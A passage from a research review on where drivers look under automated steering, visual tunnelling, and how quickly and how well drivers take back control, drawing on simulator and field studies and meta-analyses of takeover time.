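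On the approach to a bend, look-ahead gaze rose from 8.4% of the recording when people steered to 17.7% when the car steered. Inside the bend, it rose from 4.5% to 32.3%. Most of that increase was at intermediate angles, up to 18° from the guiding direction, where drivers were probably still looking at the road. Gaze beyond 18° rose from 2.0% to 8.4%, and the researchers acknowledge that drivers may have spent some of it looking at scenery.

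This is the best evidence for the assumption that drivers use the freedom automated steering gives them to look further along the road. But the extra time they spent looking at the far road came out of the time they spent looking at the near road. In 20 of the 324 bends that the car steered, drivers never looked at the near road, which did not happen in any bend they steered themselves. If one of those drivers had suddenly needed to steer, they would have had to find the guiding point first.

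Other experiments found changes in the same direction but of different sizes. In *Where We Look When We Drive with or without Active Steering*, Mars and Navarro (2012) measured the share of time drivers looked within 5° of the tangent point, the spot on the inside edge of a bend where the edge seems to reverse direction. This share fell only from 72.2% when drivers steered to 67.5% when they did not.

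Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, suspected that part of the gaze difference in earlier work arose because an automated car follows a slightly different path from a human driver, which changes what the driver sees. They therefore recorded each of 11 participants steering a simulated track and later replayed the participant's own drive with the car in control. With the view matched, participants looked at a point 2.17 seconds ahead on average under automation, compared with 2.00 seconds when steering. At the experiment's speed of 8 metres per second, the difference is less than 1.5 metres.

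Drivers' eye movements hardly changed either. In all conditions, they picked a point on the road ahead, followed it with their eyes for about a third of a second as it came nearer, and then jumped to a new one. This suggests that drivers can keep up a gaze pattern like the one they use when steering, even when they are not steering.

The set-up may partly explain the small effect, though. The scene contained only a plain of grass with white lines, and participants had to keep their hands on the wheel as if steering. In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, drivers were told only that they might have to take over, and each drive lasted two or three minutes. Neither experiment shows where people look after half an hour of uneventful automation.

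### Looking around and looking away

Wider gaze is harder to interpret when drivers are not on a bend. In *Are you in the loop?*, Louw and Merat (2017) compared manual driving with Level 2 automation on a simulated motorway, using four groups of 15 drivers. One group saw the road normally during automation. For the other three, the simulator covered the view for 90 seconds at a time, with light fog for one group, an opaque grey screen for another, and the same screen showing quiz questions to answer aloud for the third.

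Horizontal gaze was generally more dispersed during automation than in manual driving. Drivers facing the blank grey screen looked around more, even though there was no road to see. Those answering the quiz had more concentrated gaze because the questions were in front of them. In this experiment, gaze dispersion could not show whether a driver was following the road, because both wide and narrow gaze could occur when the driver saw none of the traffic.

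Once the screens cleared and a tone warned drivers that the car was uncertain, gaze patterns looked similar in all four groups. Louw and Merat concluded that situations which draw gaze towards the road centre are more likely to improve situation awareness. This is nearly the opposite of treating widely spread gaze as good scanning.

Drivers often look away from the road altogether when they have other things to do. In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012) let people choose what to do during three 45-minute simulated motorway drives. They could watch a DVD, read a magazine, do a crossword, put on make-up or play air guitar. They drove first without assistance, then with the car controlling either its speed and following distance or its steering, and finally with both. They used the entertainment more at each step.

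All participants drove the levels of automation in the same order, because the researchers wanted to study how experience carried over from one level to the next. The effects of automation therefore cannot be separated from those of boredom with a road participants had already driven once or twice. The traffic was also calm and never interfered with the participant's car, so participants had little reason to keep watching.

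The comparison in the second drive avoids most of this problem, since different people had different help at the same stage. Carsten and colleagues found substantial differences in attention to the road between drivers who had help with steering and those who had help with speed. They also cite earlier work by Young and Stanton, in which automated steering lowered workload while adaptive cruise control left it about the same as manual driving. Each system automates half of the driving task, but they evidently free different amounts of attention. The bend experiments suggest that this is because steering needs frequent looks at the near road.

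In the most recent simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator built around a real Peugeot 308. The drive alternated between manual and automated stretches, with transition phases called handover and takeover between them. Participants had no non-driving tasks. A tablet gave them information about the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and whether automation was available.

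For each area, the table gives the share of time drivers spent looking there divided by the share in manual driving. A value of 2 would mean twice the share.

| Area | Automated | Handover | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| View through the windscreen | no clear difference | no clear difference | 0.8 |
| Tablet | 1.6 | 8 | 9 |
| Speedometer | 0.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Central mirror | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

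Automation did not measurably reduce the time drivers spent looking through the windscreen. They looked at the tablet more than in manual driving, when they had looked at it very little. The researchers' model coefficients imply that during automation drivers looked at the tablet about 2% as long as they looked through the windscreen. During the transitions, that figure was between a quarter and a third, which is consistent with the tablet showing instructions. Drivers who said they trusted the system more tended to look at the tablet for longer.

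Cai and colleagues counted looking at the road and looking at the landscape on either side as the same thing, so their result shows that people kept looking out of the car, but not that they watched the road.

By contrast, participants in a study by Pipkorn and colleagues had other tasks, and the share of their gaze on the road fell from 75.4% in manual driving to 41.2% under automation. The two studies used different areas and different cars, so their figures are not directly comparable. Together with Carsten and colleagues' results, though, they suggest that automation allows drivers to look away, and that whether drivers do so depends largely on having something else to look at.

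Looking more widely can help when drivers look at something relevant. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe an experiment in which people who only watched driving films scanned more of the scene and reacted to hazards 1 to 1.5 seconds sooner than people who were controlling a car. But noticing a hazard is only part of a takeover. Schnebelen and colleagues cite another experiment in which people whose car steered itself looked further ahead but did worse at avoiding an unexpected obstacle.

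### Speed and automation together

Schnebelen and colleagues tested whether speed itself concentrates gaze, in which case the effect should persist when the car steers. At 60, 75 and 90 km/h, they found no significant effect of speed on how widely gaze was spread, whether the driver or the car steered. This counts against a large effect within that range, but the range is narrow and stops well below motorway speed.

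Drivers switched their gaze between the near road and the bend's exit more often per second at higher speeds. This may simply reflect the shorter time they spent approaching each bend. The 120-metre approach lasted 7.2 seconds at 60 km/h and 4.8 seconds at 90 km/h, so a driver who looked at the exit once per approach would show a rate 50% higher at 90 km/h without changing their habits. The average length of these looks did not change significantly with speed, which fits that explanation.

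In a real car, speed affected how people divided their time between the road and a phone. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, put 14 people in a Toyota fitted with openpilot, an add-on system that steers and controls speed. The car travelled along a straight, empty test track at 30 and 50 km/h, with a supervisor in the passenger seat. Participants only watched in some runs, while in others they named the colours of words on a phone, typed a text backwards on it, or felt for three screws in a bag of chocolate balls. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled them to take over.

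The table shows the two phone tasks. The distances are the times multiplied by the car's speed.

| Task and speed | Average glance at phone | Distance covered | Reaction time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colours, 30 km/h | 4.4 s | 36 m | 1.23 s | 10 m |
| Naming colours, 50 km/h | 2.1 s | 29 m | 1.13 s | 16 m |
| Typing, 30 km/h | 4.7 s | 39 m | 1.60 s | 13 m |
| Typing, 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 1.35 s | 19 m |

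At the higher speed, people doing either phone task looked up more often and looked at the road for longer each time. Their glances at the phone were also shorter, though the difference was not statistically significant for typing. So people were more careful at the higher speed, the opposite of what we would expect if speed simply reduced attention to the surroundings.

The extra care people took at 50 km/h did not always make up for the higher speed. People naming colours travelled a shorter distance during each phone glance at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, but people typing travelled 10 metres further. In both tasks, people reacted sooner at 50 km/h but travelled further before reacting.

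The screw-search task is the clearest evidence against relying on gaze. People could search the bag for screws by touch, and their average look at the road lasted about 12 seconds, compared with about one second for those naming colours. Yet at 50 km/h, with their hands in the bag, they took 1.38 seconds to take over, a quarter of a second longer than the colour-naming group.

These reaction times are probably shorter than they would be in traffic. The request always came after 30 seconds, so participants could learn to expect it. Taking over required only touching the wheel or a pedal, with no hazard to understand or avoid. The experiment also included no manual driving for comparison, so it can show how speed changes gaze under automation but not whether automation changes the effect of speed.

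An earlier test suggests that drivers respond to the road as well as to speed. Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, had 13 people read or write tongue twisters on a phone while a car steered itself around a closed track at 60 km/h. They looked up more often when the car approached a curve. Ten of the 13 said they did not trust the system while writing, but they kept writing, so drivers may not pay enough attention even when they know the situation calls for it.

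### Why gaze concentration has no fixed meaning

In manual driving, mental workload tends to concentrate gaze on the centre of the road. Automation tends to disperse it, whether the driver is looking further round a bend or has lost interest in the road.

Under automation, a monitoring system trained on manual driving to treat narrow gaze as a sign of overload could therefore flag a driver who is carefully watching a queue of brake lights and miss one who is gazing at the scenery. Reversing the rule would not help, because a driver lost in thought can stare straight ahead and a driver checking for a gap in the next lane has to look around.

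Gaze spread is more useful when combined with where drivers look, how long they look there, and the road situation. Long glances at one place inside the car are a worse sign than short glances to mirrors, even if both give the same standard deviation. Wide scanning makes more sense at a busy junction than behind a braking lorry.

Mole and colleagues suggest comparing a driver's gaze with a model of where they would look if they were steering the same stretch of road. Large departures from the model could indicate that the driver is not closely monitoring the car. One advantage is that this method judges gaze relative to the road instead of a fixed circle. But the drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' study who looked further round bends would also depart from the model, and many of them were probably following the road well. The method would need to distinguish such departures from those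 caused by poor monitoring.

### What an eye tracker misses

Even a perfect record of gaze would not fully show what a driver notices, because people can look straight at something and fail to register it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe experiments in which researchers removed the flicker or movement that normally reveals a change. Drivers then missed changes to traffic signs even when told to look for them. Drivers have also failed to see hazards while talking to a passenger.

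People's goals affect what they notice. In one of these experiments, participants missed changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. Steering gives drivers a constant reason to register lane markings. A driver supervising a car that has followed the markings faultlessly for an hour has less reason to, and may look at a bad marking without noticing anything wrong. This seems plausible, but none of the gaze experiments above tested it.

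Eye tracking can also underestimate what drivers notice, because people can shift their attention without moving their eyes, and an eye tracker does not record what they pick up through peripheral vision. Percent road centre can therefore overstate or understate how much a driver knows about the traffic.

Eye trackers also introduce errors. Schnebelen and colleagues' tracker was accurate to about 1.5° on the central screen and 1.9° further out. An error of 1.9° is about a metre at a distance of 30 metres, so a glance at a cyclist could be recorded as a glance at the parked car beside them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite a comparison of several trackers in which glasses made calibration harder and the data got worse towards the edges of the screen.

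Where drivers look in a simulator may not match where they look on real roads. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite a review of validation studies in which the two did not match, however sophisticated the simulator. They also describe one study of junctions in which the two were similar, provided the driving was at least moderately demanding. Supervising an automated car on a quiet motorway is usually less demanding than that. The percentages from simulator studies are therefore weaker evidence than the direction in which they change, and neither can show what drivers do when they have to take back control.

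## Simulator experiments on taking back control

Driving simulators let researchers stage takeovers that would be too dangerous to try on a road. The results suggest that a fast response is not necessarily a safe one, and that drivers can look back at the road without being aware of what is happening there. After a takeover request, drivers usually have their eyes on the road within a second and their hands on the wheel within two, but they can take ten seconds or more to work out what the traffic is doing.

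### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, the participant does a non-driving task, such as reading or typing, while the simulated car drives itself. The car then sounds a takeover request. The participant has a fixed time budget, often seven seconds, before the car would reach a hazard such as a crashed vehicle in its lane.

*What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) analysed how 89 drivers handled a demanding takeover. The car followed an SUV along a motorway at 120 km/h while participants typed text or searched the internet on the central display. They first had two easy takeovers, each with a 12-second time budget. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV swerved out of the lane 1.5 seconds before it would have hit a broken-down vehicle. The participant's car sounded the takeover request and began to brake gently, leaving 4.9 to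 6.6 seconds before a collision. A convoy was passing on the left, so the only safe response was to brake.

Researchers can take several measures from a run like this:

- Gaze reaction time runs from the request until the driver first looks at the road.
- Hands-on time runs from the request until the driver touches the wheel.
- Takeover time usually ends when the driver has turned the wheel by 2° or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down.
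- Minimum time to collision is the closest the driver came to crashing, in seconds. A car 40 metres from an obstacle and closing at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.
- Peak acceleration and deviation from the lane centre show how rough or unsteady the manoeuvre was.

The first three measure speed, and the other two, along with whether the driver crashed, measure quality. Many researchers have measured only speed. For their review, *Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assessed 107 papers and excluded 21 because they had no objective measure of quality.

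The quality measures can also conflict. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and can endanger traffic behind them.

### How long drivers take

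In the largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down 60 seconds to the handover. In another experiment, people who only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

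Zhang and colleagues investigated what lengthens takeover time by comparing pairs of conditions from the same experiment, so that the simulator, instructions and hazard were mostly the same in both. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Extra takeover time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Visual request only, compared with an audible one | 1.41 s | 4 or 5 |
| Longer time budget, compared with a shorter one | 1.35 s | 6 or more |
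| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing | 1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| First takeover, compared with the second | 1.00 s | 6 or more |
| No request, compared with a request | 0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Unpredictable request, compared with a predictable one | 0.54 s | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic, compared with an empty road | 0.49 s | 4 or 5 |
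| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 s | 6 or more |

Reading from a mounted screen adds about 0.3 seconds to takeover time, while holding a device adds more than a second, probably because moving the arms takes longer than noticing the alarm. Tasks that occupied only the driver's ears or thoughts had no clear effect. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), also sorts tasks by their visual, auditory, manual and mental demands, which is more informative than comparing "distracted" with "undistracted" drivers.

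Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. This is surprising, because simple reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time mostly reflects how quickly drivers think they need to act, and that older drivers may take over promptly out of caution.

The effect of the time budget supports that reading. Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2021 paper on takeover models, cites meta-analyses in which each extra second of budget added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, a driver warned 10 seconds earlier takes 2 to 3 seconds longer to take over, but still has 7 to 8 more seconds to spare.

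One experiment that Liang and colleagues list in their review, by Wu and colleagues, shows the pattern over a wide range of budgets at 60 km/h:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

The drivers given three seconds took over fastest, but they had less than a second to spare. Takeover time therefore can't measure readiness unless every driver has the same time budget.

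Some newer results disagree with the table of differences. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a synthesis of 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times, by 10.8% for each step up in volume. But in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The synthesis also attributes a 64.7% reduction to takeover alerts. That would shorten a three-second takeover to about one second, a far larger reduction than the 0.58 seconds above. Comparisons across studies can mix the effect of traffic with that of urgency if researchers who simulate heavy traffic also tend to stage more urgent hazards, so comparisons within single experiments are more trustworthy here.

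### Slow drivers and missing drivers

An average takeover time doesn't show how many drivers respond slowly, and those drivers matter most for safety. In one experiment listed in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. If these times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about 8% of the drivers would take longer than a seven-second budget allows, and 1% would take more than ten seconds. The drivers were under no great time pressure, so some could probably have responded faster, but the average doesn't show how many.

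Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82, so anything that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers more. They warn that their data cannot show what time budget is safe, since accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Suppose 17 of 20 drivers take over after three seconds and the other three hit the obstacle without reacting. The experimenters would report an average of three seconds, the same as if all 20 had taken over in that time. This matters most when there is no takeover request, because a driver who doesn't notice the hazard has no takeover time, so the 0.58 seconds in the table is the extra time needed by those who did notice.

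Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times came from conditions without a takeover request, and only 62 came from Level 2 automation. The Level 2 times were shorter, at 2.14 seconds compared with 2.80 for Level 3 and above. This difference doesn't show that Level 2 drivers can manage with less warning, because their hazards were often more urgent and they were less likely to be holding something. Zhang and colleagues also excluded studies that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 systems do.

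### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Drivers who have less time to take over tend to respond faster but less smoothly. Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach a stationary obstacle. Those with five seconds responded after 2.10 seconds on average, and those with seven after 2.89. Lu, who describes the experiment, notes that the group with less time braked and steered more abruptly.

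In the emergency staged by Zeeb and colleagues, only two drivers hit the broken-down vehicle. All the other collisions were with cars in the left lane, so those drivers responded in time to miss the obstacle but moved into a lane that was already full. Judged by reaction time alone, many of their responses would have counted as successful.

In a further experiment, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues tested 79 participants in four non-urgent takeovers. Participants wrote an email, read the news, watched a video or did nothing before taking over. The task made no difference to how soon they put their hands on the wheel, and little if any to how soon they intervened. But those who had been reading or watching strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the lane centre. This error is small on a wide motorway lane and not dangerous in itself, but it shows that groups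 with similar takeover times can still drive differently afterwards.

Age can also affect the speed and quality of a takeover differently. Radlmayr modelled 299 takeovers by 84 people and found that older participants took over sooner but came closer to a collision. They may have quickly grasped the wheel or touched the brake, then taken longer to decide what to do. Most participants were fairly young, so the evidence on age is tentative at best.

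In the same data, differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how hard drivers braked, while the situation accounted for much less. These individual habits hardly affected how close drivers came to a collision. Hard braking in a takeover may therefore reflect the driver's habits more than the danger.

Giving drivers more time helps only up to a point. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared for their review, the recommended time budget exceeded the average takeover time, which was only 2.65 seconds, by six seconds. That margin is uncertain because in 8 of the 11 experiments they list, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one, and so may not have reached the point where extra time stops helping.

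Giving drivers more time to take over probably helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond what drivers need and then get worse. If a takeover request comes long before any hazard is visible, the driver may think it is a false alarm. Preferences also vary, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

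### How long it takes to rebuild awareness

Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers who had been looking at the display took an average of 0.69 seconds after the request to look at the road. Drivers touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds. These movements seem close to reflexes, and neither depended significantly on how much attention the driver had been paying to the road.

Understanding the traffic takes far longer. In Lu's clip study, described earlier, people's counts of the surrounding cars stopped improving between 7 and 12 seconds, but their judgements of whether each car was travelling faster or slower than their own were still improving at 20 seconds. They also glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which suggests that people work out the layout first and then study individual cars.

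Speed was unusually hard to judge in the clips because all the cars travelled at similar speeds. The participant's car travelled at 28 metres per second, and no other car was more than 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) faster or slower. Even at that maximum difference, a car 50 metres behind would take 20 seconds to draw level. Drivers might notice a car closing at 50 km/h much sooner, and noticing it would be much more urgent. The experiment's 20-second figure is therefore best read as the time needed for a complete picture, including details that a driver could often do without.

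People may also feel ready before they are. In a pilot study for the same research, seven people watched traffic scenes and pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking over. They generally considered 12 seconds enough, but some pressed the key after about three, well short of the time it took for the count of cars to level off in the main study.

Lu also cites experiments on later stages. In one, by Samuel and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to detect a possible pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along. Others suggest that drivers may take 20 or even 40 seconds to regain fully stable control.

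| What the driver has regained | Approximate time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.7 s | Zeeb and colleagues |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.1 s | Zeeb and colleagues |
| First braking in an emergency | 1.6 to 2.3 s | Zeeb and colleagues |
| First check of the mirrors | 3 s | Gold and colleagues, in Lu |
| Number of cars nearby | 7 to 12 s | Lu |
| Normal detection of a hidden pedestrian hazard | at least 8 s | Samuel and colleagues, in Lu |
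| Relative speeds of nearby cars | 20 s or more | Lu |
| Fully stable control | up to 20 to 40 s | Several studies, in Lu |

The times come from different people doing different tasks, so they do not describe a single takeover. But the gap between the third and fifth rows is too large for those differences to explain. In an urgent takeover, a driver brakes or steers several seconds before they could fully understand the traffic around them.

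A camera that detects eyes on the road and hands on the wheel can therefore confirm only the first two rows. A driver's first look may take in little of the scene. In Lu's shortest hazard clips, which lasted one second and showed a car stopping ahead, the hazard kept people from looking at the rear-view mirror, and they reconstructed the scene less well. A driver who steers around an obstacle after such a glance may not know what is behind.

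In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues studied handovers with no hazard. Sixteen people let a simulated car drive, in some runs while playing a tablet game, and had either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before it handed over control. They could not take over early, so the researchers knew exactly how much time each person had to prepare. In the minute after the handover, people given 50 seconds' notice controlled their speed better and had more appropriate situation awareness than those given 5 seconds. Their visual search was no different, so eye tracking alone would not have shown the benefit.

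### Whether awareness leads to a better takeover

If awareness matters, drivers who keep checking the road before a takeover request should perform better after it. To test this, Zeeb and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by where they looked in the minute before the emergency. The "high-risk" group looked at the display for 97% of that minute, and their longest stretch without looking at the road averaged 44 seconds. The "low-risk" group looked at the display for 78% of the minute, and their longest stretch averaged about 9 seconds.

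The high-risk drivers braked after 2.31 seconds and the low-risk drivers after 1.63. The car, already slowing, travelled about 19 metres in that 0.68-second difference. Nine of the 20 high-risk drivers crashed, compared with 5 of the 33 low-risk drivers. Since all the groups had looked up and touched the wheel at about the same time, the difference must have arisen afterwards, when drivers were making sense of the scene.

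This is good evidence that looking back at the road does not immediately undo the effects of looking away for a long time. It is weaker evidence that looking away caused the crashes, because drivers chose where to look, and those who check the road every few seconds may also be more cautious, or quicker to brake, for other reasons. Two-thirds of drivers were in the same group as seven minutes before, which suggests that the grouping partly reflects personal habits.

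In Radlmayr's first two experiments, by contrast, changing the driver's state through long automated drives and different tasks had little effect on the takeover. Both sets of results can be right if drivers' looking habits matter more than the task they have just stopped doing, but no one has tested that directly.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) separates awareness from "spare capacity", which is how much a driver can handle minus how much the situation demands. A driver may know where every car is but have no capacity left to plan a lane change, or have plenty of capacity but not know that a van is alongside.

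In one simulator experiment, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with zero, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and three versions of a memory task. The task was to watch a blue box move around and press a button when it returned to an earlier position. The takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, and drivers had to change lanes to avoid it. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on 466 of the takeovers to see which information improved its predictions.

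Drivers with greater situation awareness responded sooner, and the link was strongest for reflexive responses. Spare capacity had more influence on the quality of the takeover, including the car's path and the drivers' own ratings. If these findings hold up, a readiness measure based on situation awareness alone would predict how quickly drivers respond better than how safely they take over.

The estimated size of these effects may be unreliable because drivers rated their awareness and capacity after each takeover, in the same questionnaire as their performance. Someone who had just had a near miss might well decide that they had been overloaded. The eye-movement data avoid that problem but are only an indirect measure of what a driver understood. A variable can also improve a prediction without causing the outcome.

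Other findings suggest that better awareness does not always lead to better driving. In the experiment by Pampel and colleagues, people who had not played the game had better awareness but steered less steadily in the first 10 seconds of manual driving. Watching the road evidently did not keep them in practice at steering. Lu's hazard clips also showed that people can reconstruct a scene well and still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

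Information can also make drivers less inclined to watch the road. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people searched for letters on a touchscreen while a simulated car drove at 70 mph towards occasional stopped vehicles. The car gave no spoken messages in one drive, announced what was ahead in another, and also suggested what to do in a third. Participants earned a point for each completed search, lost 15 for getting within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and lost 25 for a collision or for making the car brake automatically.

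With more information, people trusted the car more and did better at the letter search. The researchers considered this a success, which it would be in a car that reliably announces every hazard. They also expected trusting drivers to wait longer for instructions and so get closer to a stopped vehicle before acting. In a Level 2 car, that trust would be a problem whenever the car failed to announce a hazard.

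### Attempts to keep drivers aware

Radlmayr tested letting drivers monitor the traffic with their peripheral vision while they did something else, and found no significant effect on takeover performance. Visual tasks still reduced awareness of the traffic, and drivers with no visual task had the best awareness before the takeover. Peripheral vision may help drivers considerably when they are steering, but in this experiment it did not make up for looking elsewhere.

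Another approach is to explain the takeover as it happens. In a separate experiment, Radlmayr showed drivers where the system's limit was and why they had to take over, partly on a head-up display, which projects information into the view through the windscreen. These drivers felt safer and more satisfied than drivers with a generic display and were more willing to use the system, but they did not take over any better. A carmaker that relied on customer ratings could easily mistake the higher ratings for a safety improvement.

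Researchers have also tried to guide drivers' attention to the hazard. Some used directional requests, such as a sound or vibration that indicates which side the danger is on. Others put lights at the edge of the driver's view to signal what the car or the traffic was doing. Zhang and colleagues found that both had almost no effect on average takeover time. This doesn't settle whether directional requests help, because they are mainly meant to improve what the driver does, which takeover time does not measure. In the synthesis of 51 studies, head-up displays were associated with 14.8% shorter takeover times, but a shorter time doesn't show that the driver took over better.

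Asking drivers to look up before they have to act has worked better. Lu had 41 people drive towards zebra crossings in a simulator. In one condition, the car prompted them to monitor the road 12 seconds before each crossing, then issued a takeover request with five seconds left only if pedestrians were crossing. In the other, drivers got only the takeover request. The early prompt got drivers to look at the road, and they handled the takeover better. They also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system.

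Part of the benefit may come from the extra seven seconds. Even so, attention requests would be useful, because a car can issue them at every crossing on its map without handing over control each time. The method doesn't help with hazards that the car neither detects nor has on a map. Drivers might also start ignoring the requests if most crossings turned out to be empty, and a short experiment can't rule that out.

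### What simulators leave out

Participants in these experiments know that something will happen, whereas an owner whose car has driven itself faultlessly for months has no such expectation. Zeeb and colleagues told participants in advance that the car might not be able to handle some situations. In the nine-scenario experiment by Liang and colleagues, each takeover request came between 30 and 60 seconds into the drive, and drivers had instructions to take over immediately.

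Practice adds to the problem. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the same people went through several conditions, yet drivers were already one second faster at their second takeover. The first takeover is the one that matters on a real road. Repeated trials may also have misled some drivers in the emergency experiment. They had just had two takeovers with 12 seconds to respond, and the researchers suspect that this may have given them the wrong idea of how much time they would have in the third.

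Many participants are young. Those in Lu's clip study were aged 20 to 31, and those in Petersen and colleagues' study averaged 26. Zhang and colleagues found that studies with more realistic simulators tended to have older participants, which makes it harder to tell whether differences between studies come from the equipment or the participants. They also note calls for studies of drivers over 80.

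People who cannot get hurt may become more absorbed in a phone than they would on a motorway, and they have less reason to hurry when the alarm sounds. Both effects would make takeovers slower in a simulator than on a real road, whereas expectation and practice make them faster. Researchers cannot correct for these influences by adding a fixed number of seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of simulator effects more than the measured times. Holding a phone probably delays a takeover on a real road too, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

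## Can models based on visual tunnelling estimate readiness?

Visual tunnelling is a poor basis for estimating readiness, and no published readiness model appears to rely on it alone. Without such a model to test, the best way to assess the idea is to reason through how one would work and compare it with models that use other information.

A monitoring system could account for tunnelling in several ways. It could calculate the width of the driver's field of view from the car's speed. It could use a camera to infer tunnelling from how tightly the driver's gaze clusters. Or the driver could take a test of their useful field of view once, and the car could store the score.

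### Calculating the field from speed

The simplest rule is a straight line between the endpoints of the French road-safety figures, 100° at 40 km/h and 30° at 130 km/h, although nobody seems to have traced those figures to a study. The line falls by 70° over 90 km/h, or 0.78° per km/h. At 100 km/h, the estimated field is therefore 100 − (60 × 0.78), or about 53°, which is about 27° to each side.

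Suppose the driver looks straight ahead and another car is in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side. That car is 19° from the line of sight when it is 10 metres ahead, which is inside the field, but 35° when it is 5 metres ahead, which is outside.

| Speed | Field width | To each side | Where a car one lane over leaves the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 100° | 50° | 2.9 m ahead |
| 70 km/h | 77° | 38° | 4.4 m ahead |
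| 100 km/h | 53° | 27° | 7.0 m ahead |
| 130 km/h | 30° | 15° | 13.1 m ahead |

The straight line is itself an arbitrary choice. It gives 53° at 100 km/h, but the French leaflet gives 45°, which would move the edge from 7.0 to 8.4 metres ahead.

A more serious limitation is that the model provides little information about the hazards that matter in a takeover. A broken-down vehicle in the driver's own lane is at 0°, inside the field at every speed, while a car alongside is at 90°, outside the field even at 40 km/h. Drivers usually know about a car alongside because they saw it in the mirror or watched it draw level, but the model does not account for what they saw earlier.

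The model also needs an assumption about where the driver is looking. If the field stays centred on the road, a driver reading a phone 40° away from the road ahead gets the same score as one watching the traffic. If the field moves with the driver's gaze, whether the phone user counts as seeing the road depends, oddly, on speed. At 100 km/h the field reaches only 27° from the phone, so the road is outside it, but at 40 km/h it reaches 50°, so the road is inside it. A camera that detected when the driver was looking at a phone would give a better estimate of readiness.

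The formula also does not account for whether the person or the car is steering. At the same speed, a driver steering through traffic by hand gets the same score as one who has supervised an uneventful motorway trip for an hour.

The score is in effect the car's speed converted into degrees. It might still correlate with bad outcomes, because a faster car gives the driver less time to react and needs more room to stop. But a model can calculate those effects directly from speed and distance, with no assumptions about vision.

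### Inferring tunnelling from gaze

The eye-tracking studies showed that gaze concentration has no fixed meaning under automation, and choosing the right threshold would not solve the problem. Two drivers could have identical gaze records, with their eyes always within 5° of the lorry in front, even though only one of them would notice a motorcycle 30° to the side. No analysis of those records could reveal which driver has tunnelling.

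To detect visual tunnelling, the car would have to present something away from the driver's gaze and check for a response. Experimenters do this with lights and red balls. In a real car, this would give the driver an extra task, and the responses might show how well the driver notices test lights rather than traffic.

### Testing a driver's abilities in advance

Better evidence supports measuring a person's useful field of view, since the standard test helps identify older drivers who are more likely to crash. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a range of visual and mental abilities could predict which drivers would manage a difficult takeover.

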